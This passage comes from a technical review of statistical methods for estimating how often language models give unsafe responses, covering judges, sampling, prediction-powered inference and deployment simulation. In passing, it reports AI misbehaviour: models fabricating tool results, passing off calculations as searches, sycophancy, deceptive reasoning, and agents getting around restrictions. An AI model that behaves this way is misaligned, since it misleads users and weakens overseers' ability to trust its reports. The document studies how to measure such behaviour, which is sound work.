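If nothing is flagged, the adjusted count is zero or negative, whatever the error rates. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a case where this was badly misleading in *Catching One in Five*, their study of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in a test batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as the agent losing track of what was in the customer's basket.

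Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that flags nothing puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. This is right for their system because the check had almost no sensitivity to these defects, so J was close to zero and the absence of flags carried no information. But if a judge were known to catch 90% of defective conversations, no flags in 100 would be good evidence that at most about 3.3% were defective.

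The cause was mostly how the check was set up. It used a language model that scored each conversation and could write a note about a suspected bug. In a set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes for 125, of which 114 described problems with order confirmation or the basket. It recorded 113 of those 114 under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable heading. None of the notes changed the outcome, because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded rule.

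The conversations came from a test generator that favoured difficult multi-step orders, so the defect rate among real customers was probably lower. The human labels were also imperfect. When two reviewers independently labelled the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine.

A developer can catch this kind of failure by running the entire pipeline, including the step that turns scores into verdicts, on responses known to be unsafe. If the pipeline flags none of 100, its sensitivity to such responses is almost certainly below 3%. This check takes few labels, but the unsafe responses have to include the kinds that occur in long conversations if the traffic includes them.

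### When a test finds no failures

A test that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n. Kaur calculates that no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives a limit of 0.57%. This matches the running example's estimate only by coincidence. No failures in 2,100 trials gives a limit of 0.14%.

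These limits apply to the population the prompts came from, and they assume that the judge misses no failures. If it catches 90% of failures, the limit of 0.57% becomes about 0.64%.

Kaur also tabulates how often a model with a given failure rate would produce a clean result:

| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
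| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Finding no failures in 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. That result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A developer who wants to show that a new model has halved a failure rate of 0.1% would learn very little from it.

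Prompts that are variations on the same request weaken the evidence further, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit would rise to very roughly 2%. Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly instead of putting the reduced prompt count into the usual formula. If there are no failures, however, the developer can't estimate the correlation from the data and has to assume a value.

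Repeated responses to one prompt raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each prompt. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Estimating how often users receive a harmful response requires the rate per response, which readers can't calculate because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

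### Estimating rare outputs for a given prompt

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get an unsafe one on the thousandth try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

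Taking 10,000 samples for every prompt is expensive, and importance sampling can reduce the number. The researchers first make an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers much more often. They do this by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of examples, one harmful and one harmless. They then sample answers from the altered model and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. If a(x | c) is the probability that the original model writes response x to prompt c, and b(x | c) is the same probability for the altered model, the estimate from k samples is

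(1/k) Σ Ŷᵢ × a(xᵢ | c) / b(xᵢ | c),

where Ŷᵢ is 1 if the judge flags sample i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one does so half the time. Of 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

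The method works best when the altered model writes the same harmful answers as the original, only more often. If it writes different ones, a few samples with very large weights can dominate the estimate, or the samples may miss the original model's typical failures. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two models' word probabilities, or by letting the altered model write only the opening of an answer. They choose the settings using a tenth of the prompts.

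The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison is rather weak at that level, because 10,000 ordinary samples contain only about one harmful answer. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which the model's developer has but an outside evaluator usually doesn't.

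Importance sampling doesn't remove the false-positive floor. The original model nearly always refuses, so a refusal sampled from the altered model in the example above has a weight of about 2, roughly 10,000 times the weight of a harmful answer. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal among the 500 samples, the estimate would rise from 0.01% to about 0.41%.

### From one prompt to all traffic

The chance that a model answers one prompt harmfully is a poor guide to the chance for another, even when both make the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get round the safeguards. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the rewording most likely to produce one. If one user in 100 chose that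 rewording and the rest used the original, the average chance would be 0.28%, nearly all of it from the rewording.

The rate of unsafe behaviour in traffic is the average of each prompt's probability of producing an unsafe answer, weighted by how often users send that prompt, so it depends on the distribution of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how likely the most dangerous prompt in a large deployment is to produce a harmful answer. They fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities in a small test set and extend it, and they state explicitly that the test prompts must come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. Using 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their misuse forecasts. But they drew both sets from the same source, as did Angell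 and colleagues in a similar test, so the forecasts extend a test only to more prompts of the same kind.

How much importance sampling helps also depends on how failures are spread across prompts. A rate of 0.01% could mean that every prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of an unsafe answer, in which case 500 weighted samples on a single prompt would be enough. It could also mean that one prompt in 10,000 always gets an unsafe answer and the others never do. Importance sampling doesn't help in that case, because the difficulty is finding the prompt that fails.

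## Measuring traffic directly or simulating it

A developer who can label some responses from real traffic doesn't have to assume that anything measured on a benchmark also holds for that traffic. Before release there is no real traffic, but the developer can simulate it.

### Random and stratified samples

The simplest method is to draw responses at random from traffic, have people label them and report the unsafe share. This doesn't require assuming prior shift, because the labelled responses come from the population of interest. It requires access to the logs, permission for reviewers to read users' conversations, and enough labels to catch a rare behaviour. In the running example, only about six of 1,000 random responses would be unsafe, and the standard error would be 0.24 percentage points, which is large relative to a rate of about 0.6%.

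A stratified sample uses the judge to decide which responses to label. The developer divides traffic into groups, such as flagged and passed responses, and labels a random sample from each. The estimate is

θ̂ = Σ W_h × u_h / n_h,

where W_h is the share of all traffic in group h, n_h is the number of responses labelled in it, and u_h is the number of those that are unsafe. The formula looks like post-stratification, but the rates within the groups come from traffic instead of the benchmark. A poor judge makes this estimate less precise without biasing it, because the unsafe responses it misses are in the passed group and reviewers can find them there.

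The best split gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. In the running example, that is about 300 flagged responses and 700 passed ones, although only 2.5% of traffic is flagged. The standard error falls to about 0.11 points. Simple random sampling would take about 5,000 labels to reach the same standard error.

That standard error is a little misleading because only about one passed response in 1,700 is unsafe, so about two-thirds of the time reviewers would find none among the 700 passed responses. If they found none there and 61 among the 300 flagged responses, the estimate would be 0.51%. A single unsafe response among the passed ones would raise it to 0.65%. An interval based on a bell curve doesn't describe such jumps well. If reviewers find no unsafe responses in the passed group, the developer should still report an upper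 limit on that group's unsafe rate.

Sampling can also follow a score instead of fixed groups. If response i has probability pᵢ of being picked on each draw, the estimate is

θ̂ = Σ (Yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (1 / pᵢ),

where both sums run over the labelled responses. A response that is five times as likely to be picked counts for a fifth as much. Pinterest uses a version of this formula that also multiplies each term by the number of times people viewed the post. It picks posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant that gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection.

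Over a year of daily use, Dobi and colleagues found that adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample 6-fold to 11-fold, depending on the policy. In a simulation where 0.5% of posts broke the rules, adding the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. When they relied on the score more heavily, by raising it to the fourth power, the interval became nearly three times as wide as with the plain score, because the few low-scoring posts in the sample then had very large weights.

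Making the simulated risk score much less accurate left the estimate within 0.3% of the true rate but widened its interval by 63%. A similar loss of accuracy in a judge, if unnoticed, would bias the adjusted count.

The sampling formula corrects for how Pinterest chooses posts to label, but not for the language model's labelling mistakes. Pinterest therefore sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers to measure the model's error rates. When Pinterest applies the adjusted count, it takes the sensitivity and specificity from current traffic rather than from a benchmark. With 10,000 to 100,000 machine labels a day for each policy, the system can detect week-to-week relative changes of about 5% to 6.5%. Dobi and colleagues also found that the measured rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports would be a poor substitute.

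### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses a small labelled sample of traffic to correct the judge's flagged share:

θ̂ = flagged share of all traffic + average of (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ) over the labelled sample.

This is the difference correction that gave 6.5% with benchmark labels. When the labelled responses are drawn at random from traffic, its estimate is right on average for any judge. In the running example, a typical sample of 1,000 has about 25 flags but only six unsafe responses, so the method subtracts about 1.9 points from the flagged share of 2.5%.

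A tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the unsafe share of the labelled sample and adjusts it by

λ × (flagged share of all traffic − flagged share of the labelled sample).

If the sample contains too many flagged responses, it probably also contains too many unsafe ones, so the adjustment lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on λ. If the judge gives only verdicts, and there are far more verdicts than labels, the best λ is the unsafe rate among flagged responses minus the rate among passed ones, which is about 0.20 in the running example. The plain method sets λ to 1, which is much too high when most flags are false alarms.

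The table gives approximate standard errors for the running example with 1,000 labels, all from traffic, and 10 million verdicts.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Adjusted count | 0.51 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.45 points |
| Unsafe share of a random sample | 0.24 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.22 points |
| Stratified sample, 300 flagged and 700 passed | 0.11 points |

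The first two methods do worse than ignoring the judge. Tuning fixes this, but the judge's verdicts then add only as much information as about 220 extra labels would. Using the judge to choose which responses to label helps much more.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that part of this ordering holds in general. With large random samples from one population, the adjusted count is less precise than plain prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect, in which case the two are equally precise. For yes-or-no labels, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is as precise as any standard estimator can be. In large samples, it is equivalent to carrying over P(Y | Ŷ), the method that gave 11.5% when the probabilities came from the benchmark.

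They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, with two language models as judges and three pairs of competing models. They kept 10% of the human votes as labels and repeated the random split 1,000 times. The average widths of the 90% intervals for one model's win rate were:

| Method | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| Adjusted count | 76 to 96 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points |
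| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 27 to 30 points |

An interval 96 points wide leaves the win rate almost entirely unknown. These judges were poor, with J between about 0.14 and 0.46, and each split had only 41 to 49 labels. A better judge would narrow the gap.

Both the proof and the experiment assume that the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same population, so neither shows that prediction-powered inference is better for a benchmark whose unsafe rate differs from that of traffic. When the rates differ, the difference correction is biased, as it was in the simulation by Lee and colleagues. The choice of method therefore depends mainly on where the labels come from. If they come from a random sample of traffic, the adjusted count is noisier than necessary.

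### The R-Judge case study

In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) tested these methods on R-Judge, a public set of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants, with expert labels for whether the assistant's behaviour was a security risk. The experts labelled 52.5% of the conversations risky, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as the judge, flagged 65.5%.

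They hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the risky share of conversations, and repeated this 1,000 times. Intervals based only on the judge's verdicts were narrow but missed the true rate, because the judge flagged a share that was 13 points too high. Three ways of combining labels and verdicts all had the intended coverage. Their 90% intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than with the 100 labels alone, which is the precision that 143 to 157 labels would have given without the verdicts. The best of the three methods divided the conversations into five subjects, such as finance and programming, and labelled more in subjects where the verdicts varied more. Using the judge's stated confidence to choose which conversations to label worked about as well, but not better.

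The saving would probably be smaller in real traffic, because it depends on the correlation between verdicts and labels. That correlation was about 0.59 in R-Judge. In the running example it is only about 0.42, despite the judge's J of 0.88, because so few responses are unsafe. The case study also drew its labelled and unlabelled conversations from the same benchmark, so it didn't test whether labels carry over to traffic. Merad and colleagues say the assumption that the labelled and unlabelled sets match is the one most often violated in practice, typically because the labels were collected earlier.

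Labels therefore have to be updated as traffic changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies the method to successive batches, each with a few human labels and many automatic ones. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit for the average rate so far exceeds a chosen threshold. The limit accounts for repeated checks, so checking every week doesn't make a false alarm almost certain. But because the average covers the whole history, a new problem takes longer to detect after a long stable period. Merad and colleagues suggest averaging over a recent window instead.

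### Simulating a deployment

Williams and colleagues tested a way to forecast a model's rates in traffic before release:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model, keeping each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grader for each kind, and use the share of responses that it flags as the forecast.
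5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment and self-harm, and most of the other nine were deceptive or unhelpful behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Each simulation produced only one new response per conversation. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early tests.

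This method doesn't have to assume prior shift, because it uses no labelled benchmark. The simulated conversations contain harmless requests, long chats and rare subjects in roughly their natural proportions. The method does assume that people will send the new model similar messages, and that the model responds in simulation as it would in the real product.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes doesn't test the graders. If a grader wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, it will do so before and after release, and the forecast can look accurate even though the forecast and the observed rate are both too high. The study therefore tests forecasts of the flagged share, not of θ.

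### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One reused the previous model's rates as its predictions. The other used OpenAI's difficult prompts, which exist for nine of the 20 categories.

Simulation was better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the benchmark couldn't predict any change. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. With smaller changes included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

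Simulation also predicted the size of the rates fairly well, usually within a factor of two to five. Across 60 combinations of category and model, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because the categories differ so much in frequency, from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.4's traffic. For that model alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and about 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

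Simulation showed no advantage over the previous model's rates in the formal comparison. Before looking at GPT-5.4's outcomes, the researchers formally predicted that simulation would do better on a score that measures how probable each forecast makes the observed counts. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

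Simulation works best for categories whose rates change a lot, but a developer can't use it only for those because it can't know before release which they will be. Large changes are also the ones a developer most needs to know about, and assuming that rates stay the same will miss all of them. For example, GPT-5.2 misreported or invented tool results in 65 of every 100,000 responses. Simulation predicted a rate of 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207.

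The researchers registered a first set of forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then replaced it in April with forecasts from an improved pipeline. They hadn't yet looked at the outcomes, but the model was already in use. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors. One had made the difficult prompts look worse. In the other, they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate method look worse. The corrections raised the p-value for the comparison with the previous rates from 0.20 to 0.66, and for the comparison with the difficult prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. They don't treat the comparison with the difficult prompts as confirmatory.

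### Where the errors came from

The largest error was for calculator hacking, the researchers' name for passing off browser calculations as searches. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

In the original simulation, GPT-5.4 answered messages sent to GPT-5.2, so errors could come from the simulated environment or from the change in messages. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran an extra simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own traffic. Any difference between those answers and its real answers came from the simulated environment, since the messages were of the same kind. Comparing the two simulations showed the effect of the change in messages.

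The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the sampling system differed from the one in production, and they have since fixed this. In some categories the two sources of error partly cancelled, so fixing only one could make some forecasts worse.

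These results suggest that users' messages changed only modestly between successive GPT-5 models. They don't show what would happen if a new model attracted different users or could do something entirely new, and the researchers warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after such a change.

Tool results are harder to simulate than conversations because they depend on files, websites and other things outside the chat. An unreleased model also can't safely act on live systems. The researchers had a language model invent the tool results, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with its coding agent, Codex. Another model was then shown a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when the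 simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to online services.

Simulation can also reveal unknown kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and auditing a simulation would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and reweighting the results, as in a stratified sample of traffic.

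### Converting benchmark scores by regression

The study's comparison with difficult prompts is the nearest published test of turning benchmark results into deployment rates. For each category, the researchers fitted a line to the results of three earlier models:

log(traffic rate) = α × log(benchmark failure rate) + β.

They then put GPT-5.4's failure rate into the formula to predict its failure rate in traffic. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, they added 0.5 to each failure count and 1 to the number of trials. The table compares this regression's forecast with the others, in unsafe responses per 100,000.

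| Category | GPT-5.4 traffic | Regression | Simulation | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
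| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 |

In seven of the nine categories, the regression's estimate was within a factor of about two of the actual rate, whereas the benchmark percentages used directly can be hundreds of times too high. The estimates were far off for the other two categories, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, because GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts there, which left the regression with almost no information about the failure rate.

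Some of the reasonable predictions don't show that the benchmark was informative. Each line has two fitted numbers and is based on only three earlier models, so it can follow chance variation closely. For sexual content, the line slopes downwards because the model that failed most often on the benchmark had the lowest rate in traffic. GPT-5.4 failed slightly more often on the benchmark than any of the three, so the regression predicted a low traffic rate, but its actual rate was the highest of the four.

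Unlike a quantifier, the regression uses no responses from the new model's traffic, so it works before release, and it doesn't require the benchmark's responses to resemble those in traffic. But it does require the rates of unsafe behaviour in traffic for several earlier models, so a developer with its first product can't use it. The relationship between those rates and the benchmark results must also be stable.

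No published study appears to have applied a quantification estimator to a safety benchmark and checked the result against a known rate in traffic. Yu and colleagues reweight for a similar purpose, but they offer the result as an illustration, not a precise estimate. The evidence for quantifiers therefore comes from simulations and from other kinds of data, such as product reviews. OpenAI appears to have most of what such a test would need, since it has both graded models' responses to difficult prompts and measured rates in traffic for the same models.

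### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside a company can't usually sample its traffic, but they can use public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 randomly chosen conversations.

Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. They were right about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but are a weak basis for choosing between similar models.

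Outsiders also can't see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they look for deceptive behaviour. Without it, the average error in the nine behaviour categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

Sample size limits how precisely simulation can measure the rarest categories. If self-harm responses were as common in WildChat as in GPT-5.4's traffic, 100,000 simulated responses would contain about four of them, and chance alone could easily halve or double that number.

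WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and their age and origin may matter too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English prompts from different parts of the collection using MAUVE, a similarity measure on which lower scores mean greater difference. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, while prompts from different places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo, scored 0.05. An outsider forecasting rates in one country should therefore be cautious about using conversations from another, even recent ones.

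They also found that these differences affect how well models perform. They trained small models on prompts from one period, place or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. On average, these models lost 73% of comparisons with models trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. The comparisons measured answer quality, not safety, so they don't show that unsafe rates vary as much.

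Forecasts based on WildChat may also be less accurate for other companies' models. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's older models, and the study checked its forecasts only against ChatGPT traffic. An outsider could use WildChat to simulate any developer's model and compare the results, but could not check the forecasts' accuracy without that developer's traffic rates.

### Published rates from real traffic

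Published estimates from traffic differ in what they count, and several give only relative changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports on sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In a random sample of responses from early tests with real users, GPT-5's main model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. Its sycophancy score on a fixed set of test messages fell by 64%, so the benchmark predicted the relative change fairly well in this case. The card doesn't give the underlying rates or describe a correction for grading errors.

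In its report on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that responses encouraging emotional reliance on ChatGPT became about 80% less common in recent traffic. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. The report doesn't describe adjusting the published figures for false alarms.

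False alarms can make an improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose a grader flags 10 responses per 100,000 before an update and 3.5 after it, a fall of 65%. If one flag per 100,000 responses was a false alarm in both periods, correct flags fell from 9 to 2.5, or by about 72%. The true rate of unsafe responses fell by the same percentage if the grader missed the same share of them before and after. If the update also made unsafe responses harder to recognise, that would make the improvement look larger.

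Some developers publish enough about a monitor to allow a rough correction for its errors. According to AEI, an American think tank, OpenAI's monitor flagged signs of deception in the reasoning behind 4.8% of responses from its o3 model and 2.1% from GPT-5's thinking version. About 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of real cases. If both figures applied to each model, the corrected rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0%, almost the same as the raw ones.

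But the share of correct flags falls when the behaviour becomes rarer. If the 81% applied to o3, the monitor wrongly flagged about 1% of o3's honest responses. If the false-alarm rate was the same for GPT-5, its adjusted count would be about 1.4% instead of 2.0%. The improvement would be larger than in the raw figures, but only if the monitor's error rates were the same for both models.

Later OpenAI reports give absolute rates, including forecasts that readers can check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* used conversations with GPT-5.2 to estimate that 99.9534% of the new model's responses would not violate the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 responses. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4, so the forecast was about a quarter too low. Their improved pipeline gave 36.5, which was further off. The measured rates are the shares of responses that were flagged,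 without correction for flagging errors.

Rates for AI agents are less precise. A news report, *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, describes a monitor that reviewed tens of millions of coding-agent sessions inside OpenAI. The most common problems, including deception and getting around restrictions, each affected less than 1% of traffic. At that volume, each problem could have occurred almost never or hundreds of thousands of times.
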